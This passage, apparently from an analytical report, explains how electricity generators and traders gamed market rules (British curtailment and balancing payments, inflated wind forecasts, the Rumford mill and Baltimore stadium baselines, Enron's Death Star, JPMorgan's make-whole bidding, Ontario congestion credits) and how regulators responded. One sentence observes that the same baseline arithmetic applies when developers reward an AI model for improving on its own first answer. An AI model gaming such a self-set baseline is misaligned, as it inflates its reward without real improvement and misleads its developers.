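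Four other generators paid for breaches in 2023 and the first half of 2024. Drax Pumped Storage paid £6.12 million and the Dorenell wind farm paid £5.53 million. *SSE Generation fined after Ofgem investigation*, in Modern Power Systems, reports that SSE had to pay £9.78 million over its Foyers pumped storage station. The Beatrice offshore wind farm paid the most, £33.14 million, and told Ofgem that its breach was unintentional. Ofgem's *Compliance of Dorenell Windfarm Limited with the TCLC* records that Dorenell said the same about its own breach. Both wind farms' breaches concerned the prices they set for reducing output, not overstated forecasts.

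Together with EP SHB, these companies paid about £78 million. The payments returned money, but they show that the rule alone had not kept prices down. In 2012, DECC hoped the rule would save consumers £115–300 million over five years, assuming it worked. At South Humber Bank, the high prices lasted 20 months and ended the month after Ofgem first asked about them. That suggests generators respond more to an inquiry than to the wording of their licence.

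### Italy in lockdown

Italy had a similar shortage on a national scale. An operator needs some plants running to keep voltage and frequency stable, and conventional power stations are better at this than most wind and solar farms. When demand is low, the auction schedules few conventional stations. The owner of a suitable plant can play off-and-then-on-again, staying out of the auction until the operator calls on the plant to run.

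Holmberg reports estimates by Graf, Quaglia and Wolak that redispatch in 2017 and 2018 cost about 15% of the value of all the electricity Italy consumed, at day-ahead prices. The spring 2020 lockdown then reduced demand for weeks. Compared with previous years, the average day-ahead price fell by 45%, but the cost of redispatch rose by 79%. In all of 2020, Italy spent €1,470 million on redispatch and similar measures. The cost fell sharply in 2022.

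The comparison with earlier years cannot by itself separate the effect of market power from that of the operator's greater need for redispatch. With fewer conventional plants scheduled, the operator had to call more of them, which would have raised costs even if every owner had charged only its own costs. For the hours of peak demand in 2017 and 2018, Graf, Quaglia and Wolak compared the actual cost of supply, including redispatch, with the cost in a competitive and efficient market, and found that the actual cost was 40% higher. This difference is closer to a measure of exploitation, but it includes inefficiency as well as market power, and it depends on how well the benchmark captures the plants' real costs. Bloomberg, which Holmberg also cites, estimated that Italian producers earned premiums of about €800 million a year from redispatch.

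### Off and then on again

A plant can be indispensable because of timing as well as location. Some British gas plants used a more lucrative version of the tactic of switching off and then on again, which relied on how long they take to restart.

A large plant that switches off may have to stay off for several hours. Its owner also has to send the operator a schedule, which the owner can revise until an hour before delivery. Ofgem (2025) describes how owners used these two conditions together. In the morning, the schedule showed the plant running through the evening, when demand is highest. Shortly before the deadline, the owner changed the schedule to zero from the early afternoon. If the plant had switched off then, it could not have restarted in time for the evening. The operator had little time to find a replacement, so it paid the plant to stay on from the early afternoon through the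 evening. Plants that were already off had a similar advantage if they had a long minimum running time, because the operator had to pay for several hours even when it needed only one.

On the most expensive days, the plants charged up to £6,000 per MWh for five to six hours, according to an Ofgem statement in Utility Week. At that price, keeping a 400 MW plant on for six hours costs £14.4 million. If the operator needs it for only two of those hours, £9.6 million of that pays for the other four, when the plant runs only because it can't switch off and restart. Daily spending in the Balancing Mechanism reached a record £62 million on 24 November 2021, when spare capacity was low and the available plants were inflexible.

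The problem on such days is usually a national shortage, which calls for balancing rather than redispatch. But few plants in the country can start within an hour or two, so the operator is as dependent on its suppliers as it is when a transmission line is full.

Ofgem responded with a second rule, the inflexible offers licence condition, in force since October 2023. It applies to plants that must stay off for more than an hour once they stop. If such a plant has cut its schedule to zero during the "operational day", which starts at 5 am, Ofgem's *Inflexible Offers Licence Condition* (2023) bars it from obtaining an excessive benefit. Ofgem judges what is excessive case by case, as it does when plants turn down their output. According to Utility Week, the price test in an earlier draft was costs plus a reasonable profit.

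That draft would also have covered plants that announced a shutdown the day before. Most of the industry objected, although its trade association, Energy UK (2023), reported that a minority of members supported the wider rule because it could target high offers made at the day-ahead stage. Ofgem's *Final Decision to introduce Standard Licence Condition 20B* (2023) restored the narrower version. Ofgem worried that a wider rule might discourage plants from returning early from maintenance during a shortage, and reasoned that a day's notice gives the operator time to look for alternatives.

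### Moving the shutdown to the day before

Ofgem reviewed the rule in November 2025 by looking at winter days when the spare capacity forecast for the evening fell below 5 gigawatts. The margins in the table are what plants earned above their fuel and carbon costs.

| Winter | 2022/23 (before the rule) | 2023/24 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days with tight margins | 51 | 23 | 30 |
| Shutdowns announced on the day that the operator paid to prevent | 22 | 9 | 13 |
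| Spending on these plants (£ million) | 23 | under 3 | under 3 |
| Their average margin (£/MWh) | 421 | 75 | 82 |
| Times a gas plant stayed out from the day before | 147 | 69 | 126 |
| Spending on such plants (£ million) | 87 | 14 | 36 |

There were about four late shutdowns for every ten tight days in each of the three winters, but they became less profitable. Ofgem estimates that consumers saved £17 million over two winters.

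Some of that improvement would probably have happened anyway. The rule does not apply to plants that stay out from the day before, yet spending on them per tight day also fell, by 64% in the first winter. Spending on late shutdowns fell by a similar amount, at least 71%. In the second winter, spending per tight day was at least 78% below the old level for late shutdowns, but only 30% below it for the plants outside the rule. This larger gap is better evidence that the rule works, though two winters with a total of 53 tight days are a small sample.

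It is harder to tell whether owners moved to the tactic that the rule leaves open. Ofgem found no clear trend, partly because at least one gas plant stayed out on more than 90% of tight days even before the rule, but that share could hardly have risen. The number of cases per tight day rose from 2.9 to 3.0 and then to 4.2 in the second winter. The size of that last increase fits a shift in tactics, which Ofgem says it cannot rule out.

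The gap in the rule proved expensive on 8 January 2025. The weather was cold and still, and faults had disabled 2.9 gigawatts of cables to the continent. Two gas plants had told NESO before 5 am that they would run in the morning and stop at around 1 pm. NESO paid them between £2,900 and £5,750 per MWh to continue into the evening. A third plant interrupted its maintenance to help and received £600 per MWh. The three plants received just over £19 million in total. NESO's net spending in the Balancing Mechanism that day was £20 million, compared with a daily average of £4.6 million in 2024. None of the plants broke the rule, because they had announced their plans in time.

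However, this tactic is riskier than the old one. An owner used to be able to sell its output the day before, watch how the day developed, and withdraw only if the operator looked desperate, which made the profit nearly safe. Under the new rule, it must decide before it knows how the day will develop. On 22 January 2025, many gas plants tried to repeat what had worked two weeks earlier, but supply improved during the day and they earned considerably less than plants that had sold in the auction.

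Ofgem left the rule unchanged and said it would consider further intervention if high prices continued. It is reluctant to suppress them altogether, because a plant that runs only when supply is tightest has to recover its costs on those days or close. The problem is likely to grow. The government expects gas plants without carbon capture to supply around 5% of Britain's electricity by 2030, down from 26% in 2024, and Ofgem expects the remaining plants to have more market power during long windless spells, at least until batteries and other alternatives can replace them.

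## Payments measured against a self-declared baseline

When a grid operator switches off a wind farm, the meter can't measure how much electricity the farm would have produced. To work out the payment, the operator compares the meter reading with a baseline, which is a schedule or forecast of the farm's output. In Great Britain, the wind farm supplies that forecast itself.

The payment for a reduction is

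payment = r × (B − q)

where *r* is the price per MWh of reduction, *B* the baseline and *q* what the plant actually delivers. Suppose a wind farm would have generated 100 MWh in the next hour, and the operator stops it completely at a price of £50 per MWh. If the farm declares 100 MWh, it receives £5,000. If it declares 120 MWh, it receives £6,000, although its turbines stand still either way. Overstating the baseline by *x* always adds *r* × *x* to the payment. For a plant that the operator pays to produce more, the signs are reversed, and it gains by understating.

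In the inc-dec game, the baseline was a real sale, so a plant that oversold could lose money if no correction followed. A British generator must notify the operator of its best estimate of its output, but this may differ from what it has sold. Inflating the notification therefore does not necessarily leave the generator owing electricity to anyone.

Controlling the price doesn't solve the problem either. If a regulator set *r* equal to the subsidy the farm loses by stopping, the farm would still collect £1,000 for 20 MWh that would never have earned a subsidy. The formula applies wherever someone rewards a change from a starting point that the recipient can influence, as when developers reward an AI model for improving on its own first answer.

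### Wind farms that promised too much

A source told Bloomberg that some British wind farms routinely generated less than they had forecast. Its reporters then compared forecasts with output in about 30 million market records from 2018 to June 2023, using only periods when the operator had not curtailed the farms. Energy Voice, which carried the results, reports that 40 of the 121 farms overstated their output by at least 10% on average, and 27 of those by at least 20%.

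Bloomberg estimated that consumers had overpaid by £51 million, assuming that the 40 farms exaggerated at a similar rate while they were being paid to stop. That assumption can't be checked against metered output. The true figure could be higher, since an owner who exaggerates deliberately would do so most when expecting a curtailment. It could also be lower, because curtailment mostly happens in strong winds, when turbines are close to full output and there is less room to exaggerate. Either way, the sum is modest, at about £9 million a year compared with grid constraint costs of around £800 million in 2022, according to Bloomberg's *Why Wind Farms Are Getting Paid Millions to Turn Off* (2024).

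The direction of the errors is more suspicious than their size, because a forecaster who is merely bad at predicting wind should be too low about as often as too high. Traders at other companies told Bloomberg that forecasts for their own farms, only a few miles from the ones with inaccurate forecasts, were accurate. The companies behind the inaccurate forecasts replied that they made them as accurate as possible, hired outside contractors to help, and had never heard from Ofgem or the government about them.

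A forecast that keeps erring in the same direction is biased, but the bias may not be deliberate. A model that overlooked turbines under repair, for example, would produce the same pattern. An owner who profits from such a mistake has little reason to look for it, so the overpayment can continue for years without anyone planning it.

Ofgem opened an investigation the day Bloomberg published its findings. City A.M.'s *Ofgem to investigate claims of wind farms overcharging billpayers millions* reports that the regulator promised enforcement if it found market abuse. Two of the farms in Bloomberg's data, Dorenell and Beatrice, later made the payments to Ofgem described earlier. Bloomberg had found that Dorenell overstated its output by around 26%, according to Energy Voice. It had also found that Beatrice overstated its output by 6–10% over eleven months, according to Bloomberg's *UK Wind Farm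 to Pay £33 Million for Breaching Market Rules*. But both farms paid for charging too high a price (*r* in the formula), and Ofgem appears not to have published any finding about *B*.

### Checking the forecasts

National Grid ESO, the system operator that preceded NESO, had started measuring the problem in October 2023, before Bloomberg's report. In an open letter, *2-Step process to improve Physical Notification inaccuracies* (2024), it described inaccurate notifications as a long-standing problem that was growing more severe and more expensive. It had already warned individual generators, and it announced accuracy standards and regular monitoring. Scottish Renewables, the industry's trade body in Scotland, replied in *ESO Draft Guidance Note* (2024) that its members wanted to improve, but that three weeks was too short to examine the proposal.

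NESO's *Guidance Note* (2026) sets the current standards, under which each wind farm gets two scores a month. For the net error, NESO adds up declared output minus metered output, so overestimates and underestimates cancel out. The result must stay within 3% of the farm's available capacity. For the absolute error, NESO adds up the size of every error regardless of direction, and the limit is 9.4%. A farm that declares 20 MWh too much in one half-hour and 20 MWh too little in the next has a net error of zero and an absolute error of 40 MWh. If it declares 20 MWh too much both times, both errors are 40 MWh. The net error is therefore the better test for exaggeration.

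| Wind farms in Great Britain | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average net error (% of capacity) | 6.95 | 5.03 | 3.36 |
| Average absolute error (% of capacity) | 14.03 | 11.28 | 9.10 |
| Units that met the net limit in a typical month | 107 | 128 | 162 |

Forecasts have clearly improved. NESO credits its monitoring and the companies' work on their models, but errors had already been falling for a year when formal monitoring began in March 2025. Bloomberg's report and the operator's letter may also have contributed. NESO's own sanction is mild. A farm that keeps missing the limits gets a warning after three months, and NESO may report it to Ofgem after six.

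From January 2027, NESO will also monitor nearly all the other units in the Balancing Mechanism, with stricter limits for those that don't depend on the weather. In 2025, half of these units had an absolute error below about 2.6% of capacity, but the worst tenth had errors above 40%. Many of the causes NESO lists are mundane, such as batteries whose meters record power flowing in the wrong direction, so even a very large error is poor evidence that an operator misreported for profit.

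The wind limits allow more overstatement than they seem to, because NESO measures errors against capacity and Bloomberg measured them against output. A wind farm that runs at 30% of capacity on average could overstate every forecast by 10% and have a net error of 3% of capacity. It would be among Bloomberg's 40 offenders but still within NESO's limit.

A more serious weakness is that NESO can check a forecast only when it has not asked the farm to change its output. Its latest method excludes every half-hour in which it accepted an offer to change a unit's output, because market participants had suggested that frequent curtailment was hiding some farms' errors. The exclusion is reasonable, but it means NESO now scores forecasts only in half-hours when the farm earns nothing from a correction.

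Suppose the owner of a 100 MW wind farm forecasts its output honestly except in 400 of a month's 1,488 half-hours, when the owner is 90% sure that the operator will stop the farm. In those half-hours, the owner overstates the forecast by 20 MW. The operator stops the farm in 360 of them, which are excluded from the score. The other 40 raise the farm's net error by only 0.7 percentage points. At £50 per MWh, the owner collects an extra £180,000 that month.

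NESO expects wind farms to use the same forecasting models for their notifications as for their trading, which makes such selective exaggeration harder to explain away. According to Cornwall Insight's *Comment on NESO's Reformed National Pricing proposal*, NESO has also proposed requiring notifications to match what a generator has sold. A farm that wanted to declare an extra 20 MWh would then have to sell that energy and, if no curtailment followed, buy replacement energy. Exaggerating would carry the same risk as the inc-dec game, though that risk is small on days when a bottleneck is nearly certain.

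van der Holst and colleagues point out that monitoring works less well when participants choose baselines that look reasonable for their equipment. In their simulation, the player was a company managing the charging of electric cars, and it declared only schedules that the cars could really have followed. Its gaming still raised the grid operator's costs, which is why they propose limiting such a company's grid connection in advance.

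### The paper mill's five days

An operator can avoid self-declared forecasts by calculating the baseline from past meter readings. American grid operators have often done this in demand response programs, which pay customers to use less electricity. Customers can still influence the baseline by changing how much they consume during the period used to calculate it.

In 2007 the paper mill in Rumford, Maine, used about 95 MW and got most of it from its own generator. ISO New England, the regional grid operator, ran a programme that paid customers to take less electricity from the grid. The programme set a new customer's baseline for each hour at the customer's average purchases in that hour over the first five business days. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US regulator of wholesale electricity markets, concluded that the mill had manipulated its baseline during those five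 days on the advice of a consultancy, Competitive Energy Services (CES).

FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) describes how the mill turned its generator down each morning and bought 30–45 MW from the grid until 6 pm, when its purchases fell back to 5–10 MW. The mill and its adviser expected the extra electricity to cost about $120,000. Richard Silkman, who ran CES, told the mill it could earn this back within a week. After the five days, the mill ran its generator normally again and claimed the drop in purchases as a reduction. ISO New England paid $36,193 for the first day. The mill's share was 85%, so at that rate it would have recovered its costs on the fourth day.

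A second rule kept the false baseline in place. ISO New England updated each customer's baseline daily, except on days when it had accepted the customer's offer. Without this exception, customers who really cut their consumption would lower their own baselines and earn less the next time. The mill offered reductions on almost every working day at the lowest price allowed, $50 per MWh. That was nearly always below the market price, so ISO New England accepted the offers and the baseline barely changed for six months. CES received 5% of the revenue, or $166,841, which implies total payments of about $3.3 million. According to FERC, the mill never changed its normal routine to earn them.

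The arithmetic applies to any baseline that averages past days. Suppose a customer buys *x* MWh more than it needs on each of *N* baseline days, at a price *P*, and the operator then pays it for *D* days of reductions at a price *r*. The scheme is profitable if

D × r > N × P

With five baseline days and 100 paid days, padding is profitable as long as *r* is more than a twentieth of *P*. A longer baseline period makes padding more expensive, but the average includes older data, which may no longer describe a factory whose production has changed.

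FERC accused a second mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, of the same scheme. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013) lists the penalties for Lincoln, CES and Silkman, and its *Rumford Paper Company Settles Market Manipulation Investigation* (2013) gives the settlement terms for Rumford.

| Party | Civil penalty | Gains to repay |
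|---|---|---|
| Rumford Paper | $10 million | $2,836,419 |
| Lincoln Paper and Tissue | $5 million | $379,016 |
| CES | $7.5 million | $166,841 |
| Richard Silkman | $1.25 million | – |

Rumford was bankrupt, so FERC accepted $3.04 million in place of the full amount it owed, only $200,000 more than the mill had gained. The other three had not settled when FERC imposed its penalties in August 2013. CES's side complained that it had not had a fair hearing or a chance to cross-examine witnesses, Portland Press Herald reported, although CES had chosen an immediate decision by the commissioners over a hearing before an administrative law judge. In December 2013, FERC asked a federal court to enforce the three penalties, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Petitions District Court to Affirm Penalties in ISO-NE Demand Response Cases* (2013). By then the programme had ended, and its design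 was widely seen as part of the problem. Lincoln settled with FERC in 2016, during its bankruptcy, and CES and Silkman settled in 2020 after years in court.

A meter on the generator would have exposed the scheme at Rumford by showing that the mill was using no more electricity than usual. It would not help against a customer that actually uses more electricity to raise its baseline.

### Stadium lights before an emergency

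On 24 September 2010, people in Baltimore noticed that the lights were on at the Orioles' baseball park, although the team wasn't playing there that day. PJM, the regional grid operator, had just announced an electricity emergency that would begin two hours later. The stadium's owner, a state agency, had agreed through a company called Enerwise to reduce its consumption in emergencies.

PJM's rules let such companies choose among baselines. One method compared a customer's consumption during the emergency with its consumption in the two hours before. The stadium had two hours' notice, so it could raise its baseline after learning exactly when the baseline would be measured. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) records testimony from stadium staff that Enerwise had told them to "turn on everything" they could before such events.

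PJM noticed the irregular consumption and referred the case to FERC. Neither the company nor the stadium received payment for 2010/11 based on the inflated readings. Enerwise agreed to a $780,000 penalty without admitting or denying a violation. The settlement also covered a promise of 1.8 MW from backup generators that could not reliably run together, so the penalty was not for the lights alone.

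The stadium increased its real demand shortly before an emergency, while overstating a wind forecast requires no physical change. The stadium's baseline was also harder to replace with a better one. Same-day readings reflect the weather and the customer's current activity far more accurately than a five-day average from months before, but they are also the easiest to manipulate once the customer knows that an event is coming. An operator could give less notice, but honest customers need time to shut down equipment.

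Holmberg notes that consumers who pay a low fixed price for electricity can gain by exaggerating their demand and selling the surplus back as a reduction when prices are high. Small consumers have rarely done this because of the administrative costs, but companies now pool many of them and trade on their behalf, so more consumers may soon be able to do it.

### Fines and random selection

A fine for inaccurate forecasts would make exaggeration costly on the days when no correction follows. Suppose the operator curtails a wind farm with probability *p* and fines it *k* for every MWh by which it falls short of its forecast when it is left running. Exaggerating by one MWh earns *r* if the operator stops the farm and costs *k* if it doesn't. The fine removes the average profit only if

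k ≥ r × p / (1 − p)

The fine needed to deter generators from overstating their baselines rises as curtailment becomes more predictable. At £50 per MWh, a fine of £33 is enough when the chance of curtailment is 40%, but it has to be £450 when the chance is 90%.

Honest farms would also have to pay a fine on forecast errors. At the average absolute error of 2025, a 100 MW wind farm misses its forecast by about 9 MWh in an hour, so even a fine of £33 per MWh would cost it about £300 an hour. Fining only the net error over a month would spare farms whose errors cancel out. But a farm could then declare too much on windy days and offset it by declaring too little on calm ones, which is a good reason for NESO to keep its limit on absolute error as well.

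Random selection makes corrections less predictable. If the operator passes over some willing sellers at random, their meters record what they do without a correction, and the operator can fine those who exaggerated. In the example with a 90% chance of curtailment, passing over the farm one time in five would lower that chance to 72% and the necessary fine from £450 to about £129. However, the operator would sometimes have to choose a more expensive seller.

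van der Holst and colleagues cite two proposals of this kind, by Vuelvas and Muthirayan and their respective co-authors. Both found that a small amount of randomness can reduce gaming without making the market much less efficient, but their results assume a large number of participants. Local Dutch networks often have only one company that can provide redispatch. If the operator passes over that company, the line stays overloaded.

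## Side payments: Enron, JPMorgan and Ontario

Many electricity markets add side payments to the market price to compensate participants for congestion or guarantee that a plant recovers its costs. The operator usually calculates these payments from its own records of what participants offered, what it scheduled and what it changed. The paper mill and the stadium had to use extra electricity to raise their payments, whereas Enron, JPMorgan and several companies in Ontario raised theirs largely by choosing what to submit to the operator.

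### Enron's circular schedules

In 2000, traders in California sent the grid operator, CAISO, schedules of where they would put power into the grid and where customers would take it out. If the schedules overloaded a line, CAISO charged the traders who added to the overload. It also paid anyone who scheduled power in the opposite direction, because opposite flows cancel out.

Suppose southbound schedules exceed a line's limit by 100 MW, and CAISO pays traders $30 per MWh to schedule power north. A trader schedules 100 MW north over the line and then back to where it started over other utilities' lines, which CAISO doesn't manage. In CAISO's records, the overload has disappeared, and the trader receives $3,000 an hour. But no plant's output or customer's consumption has changed, so the physical flows haven't either. The trader profits if the other utilities charge less than $3,000 an hour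 for the use of their lines.

Traders at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, called this strategy "Death Star". Enron's lawyers explained in a memo that the company collected money for relieving congestion "without actually moving any energy", according to CorpWatch's *Internal Memos Connect Enron to California Energy Crisis*.

With another strategy, "load shift", Enron created the congestion first. Electricity Forum quotes the lawyers' description of schedules that "create the appearance of congestion through the deliberate overstatement of loads" (customers' demand). Suppose a line can carry 500 MW south and customers there need 450 MW from it. If a trader declares 100 MW of extra southern demand that doesn't exist, the schedules show a 50 MW overload. The trader then reroutes its own power and collects a fee for relieving the false overload, while companies with real deliveries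 pay more to use the line.

The lawyers estimated that Enron made a profit of about $30 million from load shift in its 2000 financial year, but a later memo from another law firm called this "vastly overstated". Even $30 million is tiny compared with the $26.7 billion that power cost California in 2001, so load shift can explain very little of the crisis.

CAISO could check declared demand against the meters, but only afterwards. CAISO's *Trading and Scheduling Strategies Described in Enron Memos* (2002) compares the two month by month. Enron's overstatement fell sharply in late November and early December 2000, then resumed from August to November 2001. Stephen Hall, a lawyer for Enron who co-wrote the first memo, testified that he raised his concerns with Enron officials in person in December 2000, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawyer says he warned Enron officials*. The comparison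 doesn't show how much of the false demand served load shift, though. Consumer Watchdog quotes a passage of the memo that describes inflating demand for another purpose, to get paid for power that nobody needed.

### Making an expensive plant look cheap

California switched to nodal pricing in 2009, but the new market still needed a side payment, for a different reason. A gas plant burns fuel to start up and to run at its minimum output, and the energy price may not cover the cost. CAISO's *Tariff Revision and Request for Expedited Treatment* (2011) explains that if owners had to recover those costs through their energy offers, prices would no longer reflect the cost of one more MWh. CAISO therefore used a make-whole payment, which covers the shortfall when a scheduled plant's market revenue is less than its stated costs. An owner could state up to twice the estimated cost of running at minimum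 output.

When JPMorgan took over the failing bank Bear Stearns in 2008, it acquired the right to sell the output of several gas plants in Southern California. The plants dated from the 1950s and 1960s and cost JPMorgan $170 million a year in rent. Running them usually cost more than the day-ahead price of $30–35 per MWh. To gain experience before it took control of the first plant, JPMorgan rented two more units at Huntington Beach from January 2010. These lost money for eight months. In September 2010, JPMorgan began bidding in a new way, which FERC describes in its July 2013 order approving a settlement.

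Each unit had a minimum output of 91 MW and a maximum of about 225 MW. Running at the minimum cost about $4,100 an hour, but for one unit the bank stated $8,199, or $90 per MWh. For the other 134 MW it offered a price of minus $30, which meant that it was willing to pay CAISO to take the energy. The average price over the unit's full output was then

(8,199 − 134 × 30) / 225 ≈ $19 per MWh

This made an expensive plant look cheap, so CAISO's software scheduled it. The next day, the bank bid slightly above the expected price to buy back the 134 MW, and the unit ran at its minimum.

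The day-ahead revenue should have reduced the make-whole payment, because the guarantee covers only what the market doesn't pay. But CAISO counted revenue only for energy that a plant delivered, and it measured this with a formula:

delivered share = (metered output − minimum) / (scheduled output − minimum)

For a unit running at its minimum, the share is zero. CAISO therefore ignored all the day-ahead revenue, even for the 91 MW that the unit did deliver. It also ignored the offers at minus $30, which would have lowered the unit's stated cost. CAISO had introduced the formula to comply with a 2006 FERC decision that CAISO shouldn't guarantee costs for energy a plant failed to deliver.

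On 22 September 2010, one of the units earned $71,962 in the market and spent $106,567 on gas and other running costs. A make-whole payment of $159,987 turned this loss into a profit of $125,382 before rent. Over six months, the two units lost $7.6 million in the market and received $34.6 million in make-whole payments. In October, the bank's traders sent colleagues a "blue sky" projection that similar bidding at all its Californian plants would earn $1.5–2.0 billion by 2018.

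### Ten quiet days

CAISO became suspicious when its total make-whole payments reached $16 million in December 2010, after ranging from $5 million to $11 million a month. It concluded that 43% of the $132 million it had paid from August to February was associated with this way of bidding. In March 2011, it began counting all of a plant's scheduled revenue if the plant ran below its schedule. In June, it began counting negative offers in full as well.

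The table applies the three versions of the rule to one hour in which the day-ahead and real-time prices are both $33 per MWh.

| For one hour ($) | Original rule | From March 2011 | From June 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated cost that CAISO counted | 8,199 | 8,199 | 4,179 |
| Revenue that CAISO counted | 0 | 7,425 | 7,425 |
| Make-whole payment | 8,199 | 774 | 0 |
| Bank's profit before rent | 7,102 | −323 | −1,097 |

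The table leaves out one deduction. If the bank's buy-back bid was higher than the real-time price, CAISO subtracted the difference from the guarantee, so the bank bid only slightly above the price it expected.

After the March change, the strategy was no longer profitable on its own. CAISO's *Tariff Revision and Request for Waiver of Sixty Day Notice Requirements* (2011) reports that the plants stopped using it for about ten days. Several then resumed it with modifications. They now lost a little money on the original strategy, but it got them scheduled, which meant they could earn money from other rules.

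One of these rules concerned midnight. CAISO's software planned each day separately, so it scheduled the end of one day without using the offers for the start of the next. The bank offered energy at minus $30 per MWh for the last hours of the day, and the software scheduled its plants at high output. For the two hours after midnight, the bank offered energy at $999. A large plant can't drop to its minimum at once, so CAISO had to pay $999 for each MWh the plants produced while slowing down. The market price then was about $12.

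Another strategy used reserves, which are promises to raise output quickly if something goes wrong. The bank sold reserves for $1 and then bought back its energy, which left the plants at their minimum output, where they were too slow to keep the promise. In CAISO's example, a unit running at 25 MW can add only 17 MW within ten minutes, but at 125 MW it can add 60 MW. CAISO had to order the plants to a higher output to make the reserves usable, just as the operator needed the northern company after it oversold. The bank's price was $999 per MWh. Orders at about this price cost CAISO almost $5.3 million in 24 hours spread over five days, including $3.6 million to make promised reserves usable.

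From April to mid-June 2011, the bank earned $17 million in the market from its plants and spent $29 million on gas and other running costs. It also received $26 million in make-whole payments and $6 million from special orders, which left a profit of about $20 million before rent.

CAISO's June filing also addressed the new strategies by ending the guarantee that covered plants' losses while they slowed down after midnight, and by limiting what plants could charge when CAISO needed to release their reserves. CAISO tested the slowdown rule on data from 2010, when nobody had used the midnight strategy. The rule would have reduced payments to only nine units, by about $88,000 in total, so it would have cost honest owners very little.

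The same filing closed a gap that CAISO believed nobody had used yet. An owner could fix its plant's output in some hours and ask high prices in the hours between, and CAISO would have to pay those prices while the plant moved between the fixed levels. According to FERC's settlement order, the bank had done this in January.

FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions and Order of Non-Public, Formal Investigation* (2011) approved the changes in August. The utility PG&E had asked for a "holistic" solution to the problems with make-whole payments. CAISO replied that it saw no evidence of a fundamental flaw in the design.

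### Twelve strategies

JPMorgan also experimented in the Midwest. One Saturday in October 2010, it learned that the Midwest operator had scheduled the bank's Michigan plant for the last four hours of Sunday. It then raised the plant's declared minimum running time for Monday from 4 hours to 20, and its price for the first 14 hours of Monday from $80 to $1,000 per MWh. The operator's software would have kept the plant on for another 16 hours, and JPMorgan would have received about $2.5 million for power that cost $123,000 in gas, but a member of the operator's staff intervened manually. The following February, the bank alternated cheap and expensive offers from hour to hour, but the operator's system blocked make-whole payments while the plant moved between them. The bank lost $139,000 that day, which suggests that such bids made little sense without the side payment.

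In California, the bank offered its plants at cost from July 2011 until February 2012, then introduced four more strategies. Two of them relied on plants that had to run for at least 24 hours once they started. The bank could offer energy at minus $30 for the three hours before midnight and so make CAISO run such a plant for 21 hours the next day at twice its estimated cost. In another strategy, the bank waited until CAISO said it would need a plant, then raised the price from under $50 to $1,000. It also bid so high that its plants stayed out of the market and CAISO had to order them to run, much as some British gas plants did.

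Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Gives CAISO More Authority to Reduce Payments Associated with Exceptional Dispatch* (2012) puts the extra cost of bids designed to attract such orders at $2.8 million for six occasions that summer. In August, CAISO asked for wider powers to limit the payments, and in October FERC agreed and opened a second investigation. CAISO's *Exceptional Dispatch Report* (2013) shows a lower volume of these orders than in 2012 for every month from January to September except June. The new limits can't explain all of the drop, because FERC had also suspended JPMorgan's permission to sell at market prices for six months from April 2013, and by June the bank had passed its Californian plants on to other companies.

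FERC counted twelve strategies, ten of which the bank had started while an investigation was under way. The two operators had made five requests for rule changes in response to its bidding. In July 2013, JPMorgan agreed to pay $410 million, a $285 million penalty plus $125 million in repaid profits. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the law. FERC's enforcement staff concluded that the bank knew the operators received no benefit from the inflated payments. In California, all the bank's energy offers had been within the permitted price range, so FERC relied mainly on its general ban on market manipulation.

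CAISO's payments depended on records of its decisions to schedule a plant or to order it to lower or raise its output. Normally those decisions are a reasonable sign that the grid needs the plant. JPMorgan learned which bids triggered them by reading the daily reports on how the software had responded.

### Ontario's two schedules

From 2002, Ontario's market calculated two schedules every five minutes. The "market schedule" ignored bottlenecks inside the province and set a single price. The "dispatch schedule" took the bottlenecks into account and told power plants and some large consumers what to do. When the two schedules differed, a participant could receive a congestion management settlement credit, meant to restore the profit it would have made under the market schedule. For a generator, the credit was

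credit = (P − b) × (m − d)

where *P* is the single price, *b* the price the generator asked for, *m* its quantity in the market schedule and *d* its quantity in the dispatch schedule.

Suppose a plant with a fuel cost of $20 per MWh offers at cost when the price is $50. The market schedule gives it 100 MWh, but a full line limits it to 60. It receives a credit of 40 × $30 = $1,200, which equals the profit it lost. If the owner expects the line to be full and offers at minus $100, the credit rises to $6,000. This is the inc-dec game, with the owner setting the buy-back price through its offer.

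Large consumers could do the same in reverse. A paper mill that claimed to value power at $500 per MWh when the price was $50 would receive $450 for every MWh that was in its market schedule but not in its dispatch schedule.

The formula has no term for a bottleneck, so Ontario also paid credits when the two schedules differed for other reasons. A plant that wanted to shut down could raise its asking price to $500. The market schedule assumed that plants could change output faster than they can, so it could show zero output while the dispatch schedule still had the plant producing 50 MWh on its way down. The credit would then be (50 − 500) × (0 − 50) = $22,500, although no line was overloaded and the owner had chosen to stop. A plant that reduced its output more slowly was paid for a larger difference. The Ontario Energy Board's *Report on an Investigation into Possible Gaming Behaviour*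 (2014) covers credits of this kind that the Greenfield gas plant collected in 2010 and 2011.

The Market Surveillance Panel, an independent body within the province's energy regulator, the Ontario Energy Board, conducted the investigation. The panel's *Congestion Payments in Ontario's Wholesale Electricity Market* (2016) puts total congestion payments at more than 1.5 billion Canadian dollars since 2002, or about $110 million a year. Almost a third went to participants in the north-west or to traders at its borders, although very few of the market's participants were there. Some of the money compensated plants for real bottlenecks, so the total isn't an estimate of gaming.

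The panel calls conduct gaming only if it finds a defect in the market, a participant who exploits it, a profit for that participant and a cost to the market. It can publish its findings but can't punish anyone. A separate enforcement division at the grid operator does that. The Ontario Energy Board's *The Market Surveillance Panel in the Renewed IESO-Administered Markets* (2025) lists two investigations among those that contributed to enforcement action such as repayments or penalties. One, described in the board's *Report on an Investigation into Possible Gaming Behaviour* (2015), looked at congestion credits paid to the paper companies Abitibi and Bowater. The other looked at the Goreway gas plant near Toronto.

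Goreway gamed the system for nearly $100 million, according to Newstalk 1010's *Ontario gas plant gamed the system out of $100M*. It paid a $10 million fine and returned a "substantial portion" of the money. The exact amount was redacted from the published report at the company's request, so the public can't tell whether Goreway kept a profit. Besides congestion credits, the panel investigated Ontario's versions of the make-whole payment, according to insauga's *Brampton Power Plant “Gamed” Ratepayers for Millions*. Under one of these programmes, Goreway submitted $165 million in costs, some of them "obviously inappropriate". Electricity Forum's *Investigation reveals power company 'gamed' $100M from Ontario's electricity system* reports that an audit found nine generators had overbilled by a total of $200 million.

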